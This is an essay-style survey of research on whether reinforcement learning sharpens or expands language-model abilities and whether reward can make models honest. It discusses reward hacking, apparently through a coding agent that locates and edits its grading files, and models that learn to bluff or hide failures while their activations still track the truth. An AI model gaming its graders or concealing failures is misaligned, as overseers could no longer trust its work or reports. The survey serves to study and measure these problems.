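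It is much less clear whether reward produced the gain. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a better model extends coverage, and this curriculum includes imitation in every round. A few dozen examples is very few for this kind of training, but Cai and colleagues report no model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

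Some of the baseline scores also look too low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning, yet it solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts. A limit on answer length, or some other test setting, may have lowered its score. If so, part of the later gain could come from learning to work within that setting.

In the control runs, ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's 256-attempt score on all three tests (from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025) but lowered the Llama model's score on all three.

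### Learning to combine f and g

Mathematics is a poor subject for settling the dispute, because nobody knows exactly which problems and methods the pretraining text contained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented a task for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. In this task, a skill is the ability to predict what a particular function does to a string of letters, such as reversing or repeating it. The functions have names like func_16, which don't reveal what the functions do.

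First the model learned each function separately. It predicted the output from the definition and an input, and trained on its own correct answers. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked for the results of combinations, such as applying func_2 to the output of func_16. A GRPO-style algorithm rewarded the model only for a correct final string.

Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included two-function problems, the model learned to solve unseen pairs and improved on problems that nested more functions than it had trained on. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same problems had no such effect.

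The improvement also carried over to Countdown, a different task in which the model must build an expression that equals a target number. A model that had practised combining string functions did better at Countdown than one that hadn't, provided it already had Countdown's basic skills.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* also compares pass@k at different depths. On single functions, the base model catches up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows, as Yue and colleagues saw. It catches up less fully on pairs, and with three or more functions a large gap remains even at high k. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier negative results hold only for tasks the base model already does well.

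These results suggest how both views could be partly right. The base model sometimes solved two-function problems, so reward could reinforce those successes, and training at that depth mostly sharpened. But it apparently reinforced a general habit of feeding one function's result into the next, which made deeper problems solvable. Sharpening on easy problems can therefore produce expansion on harder ones, because the same weights handle both.

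Other experiments have had mixed results. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same string functions and also finds that reinforcement learning after fine-tuning helps with new combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) tests chains of finite-field calculations and finds no improvement from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts unless the earlier fine-tuning included some two-part chains. Perhaps the models without those examples never completed a chain, so they never earned a reward, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models could begin with pairs they sometimes got right. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but did not reliably combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that needed a new kind of strategy.

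*Where RL Breaks* (2026) accepts that long or staged training can go further than ordinary training, but holds that the base model still sets the limit, because reward builds new strategies only out of skills the model already has. This view is compatible with expansion, but it restricts which new behaviours reward can build.

### What happens to individual chess moves

A pass@k curve combines results from many problems, so it can hide gains on some and losses on others. Chess lets researchers examine single decisions, because each position has a limited number of legal moves and a program can check which is best. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned these models to list possible continuations before choosing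 a move, as a substitute for written reasoning, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move in the solution.

They first tested whether reinforcement learning had simply exaggerated the model's existing preferences. If it had, the new probability of each move would be proportional to the old one raised to some power α greater than 1:

π_new(move) ∝ π_old(move)^α.

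With α = 2, for example, two moves with probabilities of 60% and 40% would change to about 69% and 31%. This never changes which of two moves is more likely. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting single α was 1.35 after 750 steps, so there was some exaggeration, but it accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new probabilities. Even fitting a separate α to each position accounted for only about half of the difference in a typical position.

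Shen and colleagues then sorted positions by what had happened to the correct move. These are the main categories:

| Change | Before reinforcement learning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying a correct move | Correct move is among the model's top three | Still in the top three, and more probable |
| Discovering a correct move in the tail | Correct move is outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | In the top three |
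| Amplifying a wrong move | A wrong move is the model's first choice | That move is more probable, and the correct one is outside the top three |

On the easiest of five puzzle levels, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves the model already preferred. As the puzzles got harder, it more often promoted correct moves that had initially been unlikely, but it also amplified wrong moves more often. On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then gradually made the right move the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a considerable share of the probability.

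Reinforcement learning can also amplify wrong moves, which helps explain why models can discover moves without gaining coverage. For the larger chess models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts stayed nearly flat during training and in some cases fell slightly. Shen and colleagues attribute this to gains in some positions and losses in others. The flat curves that Yue and colleagues report could result from a similar mixture.

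"Discovery" overstates some of these changes. A move with a probability of 4% would turn up in about 28% of groups of eight samples, so a search would find it quickly. But if a puzzle needs three moves and the model gives each a 4% chance, it finds all three only about once in 16,000 attempts. The whole solution is then outside the model's repertoire at any ordinary sampling budget, even though each move is easy to sample.

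### Were the new solutions only very rare?

A defender of the selection view can reply that the base model could already produce the "new" solutions, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Neither *ProRL* nor the curriculum study rules this out, and for single chess moves it is often true by definition.

Drawing more samples without a success lowers the upper limit on the success rate but never brings it to zero. No experiment can therefore refute the strictest form of the objection, which is why a repertoire needs a stated sampling budget. A more useful question is whether training found a rare solution and repeated it, or whether the model assembled one that had never been rewarded. An experiment can answer this if the test problems are harder than any in training and the researchers know the pretraining data and can check each step.

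Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, meet all these conditions with a small artificial language. Each of its rules replaces one symbol with a string, such as b with dff. A model can also apply a rule backwards, contracting dff to b. They pretrained a model from scratch on chains of these single steps. They then gave it long strings to contract back to the original symbol, and rewarded it only if the steps had the right format and the last symbol was correct.

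The model had 256 tokens for each answer. A step-by-step solution fits into this space at difficulty 1, is one step too long at difficulty 2, and grows by one step with each level up to difficulty 5. The model can therefore solve the harder problems only by finding shortcuts. It can merge consecutive steps or carry out independent steps at once, neither of which appeared in the pretraining data. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can merge the two steps and go straight from bae to a.

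The base model solved 62.5% of the problems at difficulty 1 within 1,024 samples, 18.75% at difficulty 2 and one of the 16 at difficulty 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at difficulties 4 and 5. If the samples were independent, this puts its average success rate on those 32 problems below about one in 11,000. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems of this kind within 16 samples.

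Reinforcement learning used only problems of difficulty 1 to 3, so it could not have found and repeated a rare correct answer to a harder problem. The model learned the shortcuts on easier problems and applied them to harder ones.

For roughly the first 5,000 training iterations, the model mainly got better at single steps. Merged steps then became more common and overtook single steps at around iteration 12,500. If training had stopped early, the run would have looked much more like sharpening.

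Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also tried plenty of shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the language. The explanation is that GRPO learns from wrong answers as well. Suppose that a group of G answers contains n correct ones, and that a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the answers with that step gives a total proportional to

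k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

which is how often the step occurs in correct answers minus how often it occurs in wrong ones. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of those 4 and in 9 of the 12 wrong ones, the total is 0.5 − 0.75, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning would copy it from the two correct answers.

This is good evidence against the strictest selection view, but only for a narrow kind of novelty. The base model already knew every rule and, with more room, might have solved the harder problems one step at a time; reward taught it a shorter procedure. Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, it found compressed solutions within 16 samples that it had rarely produced in 1,024, and it applied its shortcuts to one type of problem that training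 had never required. However, they did not control the pretraining data, and the model occasionally produced compressed solutions before GRPO, so the objection still partly applies.

### Targets that no human text contains

If reward can build new behaviours outside toy tasks, developers can aim for behaviours they have no examples of to imitate, such as finding a result that nobody has found or judging better than any available person or model. Part of honesty for a language model would be reporting what it itself knows, and human-written text contains no examples of a model doing this. On the expansion view, reward could build such behaviour from simpler abilities.

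The experiments suggest that reward can build new behaviours under two conditions. The model needs easier versions of the task on which it sometimes succeeds, like Yuan and colleagues' pairs of functions, and there has to be a way to tell when it succeeds. In these experiments a program checked this perfectly. Even so, reinforcement learning made the chess models more confident in some wrong moves, especially on hard puzzles. A model trained with a perfect grader can therefore still get worse on difficult cases it is given later, which is a concern if people want to rely on its judgement there.

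### Why a good starting point protects less

This ability to build new behaviours worries some people who think about AI safety. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, argues that models trained only to predict human text are relatively safe. Such a model learns to produce what humans would write, so training does little to push it beyond human intelligence or to make it plan ahead or deceive strategically. Reinforcement learning on hard problems rewards whatever solves them. In the post's view, it therefore rewards planning and removes human intelligence as a natural limit. It also makes the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because the reward depends on the answer and not on whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached it.

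Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One pointed out that a model rewarded for answering questions correctly is under less dangerous pressure than one rewarded for achieving things in the world, although he expected developers to build agents as well. Another said that, for the same overall ability, he preferred a weaker text predictor that reasons at length in words to a stronger one that reasons internally, since people can read the words. A third replied that the words give only a partial picture of a process that remains hidden. The post's author rejected the comparison because it takes the level of ability as given, and he thought the priority should be to avoid dangerous levels altogether.

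The post's argument depends on reward being able to expand what a model can do. If reward only selects among existing behaviours, a trained model still does things that its earlier training, mostly on human text, had made reasonably likely. Its strategies could be unpleasant, but people could in principle have found them by sampling the base model heavily before reward training began. That sampling would miss strategies that first arise during reward training.

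Developers might try to get powerful abilities without this risk by collecting a model's attempts, having a grader label them, and training the model to imitate the good ones. People could then inspect the examples before the model learns from them. But rejection fine-tuning, which is close to this proposal, fell short of reinforcement learning in both the string and the rewriting experiments. And if no person or model has yet done a task, there would be no good attempts to collect. These points don't prove that powerful abilities require reinforcement learning, but they suggest that developers who avoid it would give up some capability.

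Expansion also weakens the case for protecting a model by giving it a good disposition beforehand. In Geodesic's toy model, the options are fixed from the start, and a hack that begins rare enough stays rare for a long time. But a real hack may consist of several steps that are each useful in honest work. Suppose a programming agent could cheat by finding the files that grade it, working out what they check, and editing files outside its own code. If it takes each step 1% of the time, independently of the others, it takes all three about once in a million attempts. Ordinary training may reward each step separately, because programmers need to find files, understand tests and edit other people's code. Once each step occurs 30% of the time, all three occur together in 2.7% of attempts, and at least once in about a fifth of groups of eight attempts. The hack's early rarity then no longer protects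 against it, even though the hack itself has never been rewarded.

From then on, the selectivity that helped the rewriting model works against the developers. GRPO discouraged invalid shortcuts because they were more common in failed answers, but the same comparison strengthens a successful hack, which occurs more often in rewarded ones.

Documents about well-behaved AI can't describe a strategy that nobody has thought of, but they might still make a model less likely to adopt one. A person who dislikes cheating can reject a way of cheating they have never seen before, and a model's disposition might cover new strategies in a similar way. The effect of Tice and colleagues' documents carried over to new scenarios, but in those scenarios the model only chose between actions that someone had already written down. Neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI set out to test strategies that a model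 develops during reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this directly by training two models, one with such documents and one without, on tasks where the only hack is a combination that neither has produced before. They could then compare how often each model adopts it.

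## The view that it depends on which parts the model already has

Some researchers think there is no general answer to whether reward builds new abilities, because the same training can strengthen old behaviours, build new ones or do nothing, depending on what the model could do beforehand. The model's accuracy before that training often isn't enough to show which will happen. In *Select and Improve*, researchers taught a small model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic in which some problems are easiest to solve forwards from the starting number and others backwards from the result. One copy learned only from forward solutions and another from a random mix of both. Each then got about 80% of short problems right. After identical reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only copy levelled off at about 60%, while the mixed copy reached at least 95% because it had learned which method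 suits which problem. The forward-only copy couldn't learn this because it had only one method.

Qu concludes that we should ask what further training can do for a particular model on a particular task, and proposes two measurements to make before training starts.

### Two measurements

The first is whether the model can already produce complete solutions. Qu estimates this for each problem as pass@K, where K is the largest number of samples the experimenter can feasibly draw.

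The second is whether the model can perform each component skill, or primitive, on its own. To measure this, the experimenter breaks a correct solution into steps and writes a separate test for each. The test gives the model the right intermediate result and names the operation to carry out, so the model doesn't have to plan anything. If the model succeeds at step j with probability qⱼ, its score for the whole problem is

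c = min(q₁, …, q_m).

Qu uses the lowest reliability among the steps as the score because one unreliable step can spoil a solution. A model that performs four steps with 99% reliability and a fifth with 10% scores 10%.

Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a known solution and measuring how often it finishes correctly. A large improvement over its unaided success rate suggests it has trouble assembling the solution, although the given steps may have included one it can't do. Telling these two explanations apart requires the separate tests of each step.

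### Three regimes

The two measurements give three regimes, each with its own prediction and remedy.

| Regime | Samples complete solutions? | Performs each step alone? | Predicted effect of reward | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Yes | Yes | Success in one attempt rises much more than success in many | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Rarely or never | Yes | If training works, both rise | Reinforcement learning if some attempts earn reward; otherwise examples of combined steps, easier problems or rewards for intermediate steps |
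| Acquisition-limited | Rarely or never | No | Little or none | Midtraining or imitation to teach the missing steps |

On this account, the results of Yue and colleagues don't conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, because Yue's results mostly show amplification, while Yuan's come from a composition-limited task on which some attempts already succeeded.

A model might also solve whole problems while failing tests of the individual steps. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurements. The model may be using a different method, it may have memorised the answers, or the tests may be badly written.

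How accurate the reward needs to be also seems to depend on the model's starting point. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with correct rewards and with random ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 40.8% to 71.0% with correct rewards and to 57.5% with random ones. On a set of logic puzzles, it rose from 1.5% to 42.6% with correct rewards but only to 10.2% with random ones. Memorisation may explain part of the MATH-500 result, since the model could often complete a problem's text from its first 60%. But random rewards also nearly doubled its score, from 27.2% to 53.6%, on reasoning problems that showed no sign of such leakage. If a model is already fairly good at a task, improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the grader rewards the right thing.

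### Mastering every step is not enough

Qu's experiment with digit strings, mentioned earlier, tested this framework. It used two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 41250 gives 12504 and then 42504. Every test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

The three models had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Qu taught some copies only F and others both operations, then gave some copies in each group 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. All copies went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. Each cell below gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, in that order.

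| Earlier training | Problems solved within 64 attempts, before reward | Success in one attempt, after reward |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3 / 2 / 9% | 17 / 23 / 40% |
| F and G separately | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 48 / 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18 / 63 / 7% | 45 / 98 / 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89 / 99 / 53% | 99 / 99 / 87% |

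The copies that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but none of the three solved a single test problem before training with reward. Errors on individual steps don't explain this, since 99% reliability per step would give about 96% on a four-step problem. Only Gemma, which had occasionally solved training problems, then learned anything from reward. A hundred mixed examples were enough for all three to start learning from reward.

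In 17 of the 18 cases, whether a copy had solved any test problem beforehand correctly predicted whether reward helped. Testing the steps separately was less accurate. The copies that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed examples got G right at most 1% of the time when tested on it alone, so they would be classed as acquisition-limited. But reward raised their success rate to between 17% and 40%, apparently because they had learned to use G only inside a longer solution. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that testing the steps improves the prediction once we know whether the model samples complete solutions.

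Testing a model on the steps may still help predict how much preparation it needs. After 100 mixed examples, the copies that had first learned only F solved none of the problems, while those that had learned both operations solved between 7% and 63% within 64 attempts.

Somewhat larger models also have trouble switching between skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on single insertions or single deletions improved their performance little or not at all on tasks that mixed the two. Training on mixed sequences improved performance on those tasks and taught the single steps about as well as training on single steps did.

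*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* treats routing, or deciding which intermediate result to use next, as a separate skill. When the researchers left a skill out of reinforcement learning, adding practice on that skill alone didn't make up for the omission, but adding combinations that used the skill did. Developers therefore can't count on reinforcement learning to combine the parts of a task after training a model on each one.

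### What theory says about sampling complete solutions

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make the idea of having a solution within reach precise. Let π̂ be the pretrained model and π a model that does the task well. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[π(y)/π̂(y) ≥ N], with the answer y drawn from π.

The paper measures coverage by the chance that a good answer is at least N times rarer under the pretrained model. It proves that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when someone draws about N answers and keeps the best. For training methods like GRPO, it says only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

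Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on training itself, for a simplified class of models. In their framework, an algorithm learns about a model's possible answers by sampling them. The number of samples it needs is at least on the order of

min(C, exp(R_max/β)),

where C is the largest factor by which the best penalised model raises the probability of any answer, R_max is the maximum reward, and β is the penalty coefficient, as before. For the one-in-a-million behaviour in the earlier example, with β at 0.05, C is about a million and the other term about 485 million, so training needs something like a million samples. It doesn't necessarily need a million graded answers, because an algorithm that chooses carefully which answers to have graded can manage with far fewer. This matters when the graders are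 people.

Grading each step can reduce the number of graded answers needed much further, provided the grader can judge unfinished answers. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) considers problems with a single correct answer of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. If the base model does no better than chance, a reward for the finished answer may require a number of graded answers that grows like kᴺ. If the grader can say after every token whether the answer is still correct, the number grows like N × k. With ten possible tokens and an eight-token answer, kᴺ is 100 million and N × k is 80, leaving out factors that both cases share.

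These limits are worst cases for models whose internal features stay fixed during training. They don't rule out the transfer from easy to hard problems that Yuan and colleagues found.

Sampling complete solutions isn't sufficient either. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, describe a task with two steps and two options, which we can call A and B, at each step. Choosing A twice always succeeds, choosing B twice succeeds on half of the problems, and mixing them always fails. Suppose the model chooses A with probability p at each step. If it starts with A, it succeeds with probability p, and if it starts with B, with probability (1 − p)/2. Reward therefore strengthens A only if

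p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

At p = 0.3, the model produces the fully correct solution in 9% of its attempts, often enough for it to turn up in any ordinary training run. But in 24.5% of attempts the model chooses B twice and is rewarded, and training converges on a model that always chooses B and is right half the time. Under Qu's framework, the original model would count as ready for amplification, but training would amplify its tendency to choose B rather than the correct solution.

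### How few choices carry the improvement

If a model already has the skills a task needs, training may only have to change its decisions at certain points. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a version of it trained with GRPO. At each step, both models rank the possible next tokens. If their top-ranked tokens differ, the combined system uses the trained model's top-ranked token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

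On 120 AIME problems, the base model was right in 10.0% of attempts and the trained model in 19.3%. The combined system achieved about 90% of that improvement, reaching 18.4%, although only 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports similar results from an earlier experiment, which also found that putting a small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

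Some of the effect came from the trained model's usual first word, "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with it raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. When the base model started with "Alright" but used its own first choice at the points where the two models differed, accuracy was only 14.7%, so most of the later improvement depended on the trained model's particular choices.

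Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce those choices with simple rules. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at certain kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Exaggerating the base model's existing preferences also did not consistently improve its results on AIME. These findings count against the simplest version of the selection view, in which training just makes likely text more likely.

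The result shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution once something steers it, but the 4% figure doesn't mean that the steering is simple. The combined system's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 tokens per answer, and each one changed what the base model wrote next. The trained model also had to read every position to determine where to step in.

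The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this proves that training created new lines of reasoning, because the combined system is neither of the original models.

### Applying the measurements to honesty and research

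Qu's experiments used very small models, two known operations and a program that checked every intermediate result. Real tasks don't come with a list of steps, so someone can change the model's score without changing the model by splitting a difficult step into finer ones. Qu also has no principled way to choose the thresholds between regimes. And if a model learns something it shouldn't be able to learn under the framework, a defender can always say the list of steps was wrong. Qu's answer is to settle the list and the classification before training begins, so the prediction can at least turn out to be wrong.

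Suppose developers want a model to report honestly on experiments it has run. For the first measurement, they could set up experiments with known outcomes, including failures the model could hide, and count how often it produces an accurate report in 64 attempts. For the second, they might test whether the model can read the logs correctly, separate the evidence in them from its own guesses, and describe the result without misleading anyone.

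But testing a single skill means telling the model what to do. A model may list every failure when asked and still leave them out of a report when nobody asks. Developers mainly want to know whether it will disclose failures unprompted, which these tests can't show because they prompt it to. Developers could add willingness to disclose to the list of skills they test, but testing it would mean giving the model the whole task again. If they leave it out, a model that conceals failures for a bad reason may look like one that only needs practice combining its skills.

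With original research, even the first measurement is difficult, because nobody has the correct answer to a question that hasn't been solved. Developers could test whether the model can use earlier literature to reach findings published after its training data ends. They could also give it the question and the experimental design and test whether it can finish the project. But both tests measure whether the model can rediscover what people found, so a different result of equal value would count as a failure.

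Researchers would probably also disagree about what the component skills are. Most would include reading the literature, designing experiments, writing code and analysing data. Some would add choosing a worthwhile question. Suppose a model does the first four well but never produces a good project. If the developers leave choosing a question off the list, the model is composition-limited, and they should train it on whole projects, starting with easy ones. If they include it and the model fails at it, the model is acquisition-limited, and they should first find a way to teach it that skill. They can't determine from the measurements which list is right.

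## Whether reward can make a model honest

A model is honest if it asserts only what it holds to be true and says so when it doesn't know. An answer key alone can't measure this, because it checks only accuracy, which is whether a statement matches the facts. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training text is inaccurate but still honest, provided it has learned nothing that contradicts the misconception. A model that guesses a date and presents it as known is dishonest even if the date is right.

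Researchers can't easily tell what a language model holds true, so they rely on indirect measures. They may check whether the model gives the same answer when nothing rewards a different one. They may also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe separates true claims from false ones but the model still asserts the false ones, the model has information that its statements don't reflect.

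The dispute over sharpening versus expansion matters less for honesty than for research or judgement, because models already give honest answers often enough for reward to reinforce them. The open questions are whether a grader can tell an honest answer from a convincing bluff, and whether reward makes a model honest or only makes it look honest to the grader.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Ordinary grading encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right does better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers can fix this by making a wrong answer cost λ. A model that is right with probability p then earns p − (1 − p)λ on average by answering, which beats abstaining only if

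p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) traces this rule to C. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers. It also describes an approach by Damani and colleagues, who have the model state its confidence q and add a Brier score to the reward. The penalty is (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is lowest at q = p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

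Both methods need a grader with access to the right answers, and they can go wrong even with one. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers. At first, 70% of the model's answers were right, so the break-even penalty from the formula was about 2.3. Under harsh enough penalties, the model learned to say "I don't know" to almost every problem, including ones it could solve, which is also dishonest.

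### When a bluff pays for certain

Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study cases in which a grader can check one verdict but not the other. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. Tests cannot confirm CORRECT, because they may miss a bug. The reward is r for BUGGY with a valid counterexample, 0 for BUGGY with an invalid one, and b for CORRECT.

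On a buggy program that the tests miss, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt to show the bug earns r with probability p, so it averages pr. GRPO compares answers within a group, so honesty should tend to survive when

pr/b > 1.

Take p = 0.7 and b = 1. If a valid counterexample also earns 1, honest attempts average 0.7. In a group with four attempts and four bluffs, the expected mean reward is 0.85, which gives a bluff an advantage of +0.15 and an attempt −0.15 on average. Training therefore makes bluffing more common, even though most honest attempts succeed. If a valid counterexample earns 1.5, attempts average 1.05, the ratio is 1.05, and training favours honesty. The break-even value of r is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. (These figures leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as the experiments did. The division would move the threshold.)

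The researchers tested the rule on two code models, the school mathematics task and logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model earned b for saying that the goal follows, even without a proof. It earned r for saying that the goal doesn't follow only if it correctly listed everything that does follow. The researchers counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and as surviving if it did so in at least 60%.

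No run that started with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. In six of the seven combinations of model and task, the researchers found both a ratio at which honesty collapsed and a higher one at which it survived. In four of those six combinations, 1 fell between the two ratios, and in the other two, the range between them lay just below 1. The ratio calculated before training therefore predicted most of the outcomes, though the calculation needs a correction near the threshold.

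### Why the threshold moves during training

The correction is needed because the success rate, p, changes. In the worked example, setting r to 1.35 gives a ratio of 0.945, so bluffing increases at first. But if practice raises p above 1/1.35, or about 74%, while the model still makes some honest attempts, those attempts start to earn more reward than bluffs. The title calls this a race because if the model stops making honest attempts before then, it has nothing left to improve.

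To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a lottery, which rewarded honest attempts with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate, whether or not they were valid. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average rose as the attempts got better. On the easier puzzles, where the ratio began at 0.95, honesty in all four models trained with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate had risen from 77% to about 86%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. All the lottery runs collapsed.

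Runs just above the threshold also got worse before they got better. The model trains on correct programs as well, where CORRECT is the right answer, and because it uses the same weights for both, this also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards problems on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the relative strength of the push from the correct programs. Once the model reliably recognises correct programs, κ shrinks and honesty can recover. On the puzzles, honesty fell mildly, from 99% to between 84% and 94%. In the code models, at a ratio of 1.25, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

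Leaving out the correct programs removed the dip in the one run without them. After 10 steps, the model caught 92% of the buggy programs, compared with 26% with correct programs included. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy.

Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high does similar damage. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, because the reward for reporting bugs was so large that they reported bugs that weren't there. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that the useful range for these models ends at about 2.2.

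They propose a schedule called "generous, then cut", in which developers first train with the checker at a ratio comfortably above 1, then lower the reward for honest attempts once the model's success rate has risen enough to keep the new ratio above 1. On the harder puzzles, the original model succeeded in 66% of its attempts, so setting r/b to 1.39 gave a ratio of 0.92. When trained that way from the start, it fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended at 20% to 47%. A copy first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists succeeded 77% of the time, so the same payoffs gave a ratio of 1.07. It stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78% to 82%.

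#### The truth was still there

The collapsed models had learned to claim that nearly every goal followed, but their activations still separated the true claims from the false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the easier-puzzle model before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the probe scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. This is good evidence that reward had taught the models to bluff.

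To work as a lie detector, the probe would need a new cutoff, set using fresh examples with known answers. Training kept the scores in order but shifted their values, so with its original cutoff the probe labelled 55% to 98% of the false claims as true, depending on the collapsed model.

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and at most 200 training steps. Many of the threshold estimates are based on single runs, and the threshold for the code models could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2. More importantly, honesty in these experiments always came with something a program could check. Many honest statements come with nothing a program can check, and claims that no supervisor can check are a harder problem.

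### When the reward ignores honesty

Many training runs reward a model only for solving the task and ignore what it says about its own failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects honesty. They used Countdown, the arithmetic task on which Yuan and colleagues tested transfer. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to admit when it hadn't found a solution, which it did in about 68% of its failures. They then ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions.

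The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The average admission rate was 63%, barely different from the original model's, and half the models admitted more than the original did. In these runs, a model's honesty after training depended largely on chance, and reward didn't systematically reduce it.

Very small differences led to large changes in disclosure. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters rounding, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they restored one model from halfway through training and continued training it ten times with different random samples. Disclosure ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such tests.

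The same instability appears in behaviour unrelated to honesty. The researchers taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" in about half of its answers, with no rule for when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, the model followed the rule perfectly in nearly every run. Behaviour can drift when training doesn't determine it, and training often doesn't determine whether a model admits failure.

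A developer could reward admissions directly. Feng and colleagues found that this can restore admissions while the model still produces some. On programming tasks, however, reward alone failed once admissions had disappeared from the model's samples. This is the same search problem, except that the model lost the behaviour during training.

Another remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, but only on failed answers in the right format. In the small model, this cut the spread in disclosure by about half but lowered the share of problems solved by 6 percentage points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, average disclosure was 80% with the penalty and 32% without it, and the model solved slightly more problems with the penalty. The penalty preserves the model's initial honesty, so it can't help a model that starts out dishonest. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models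 did not show the same large spread, so the problem may depend on the model family.

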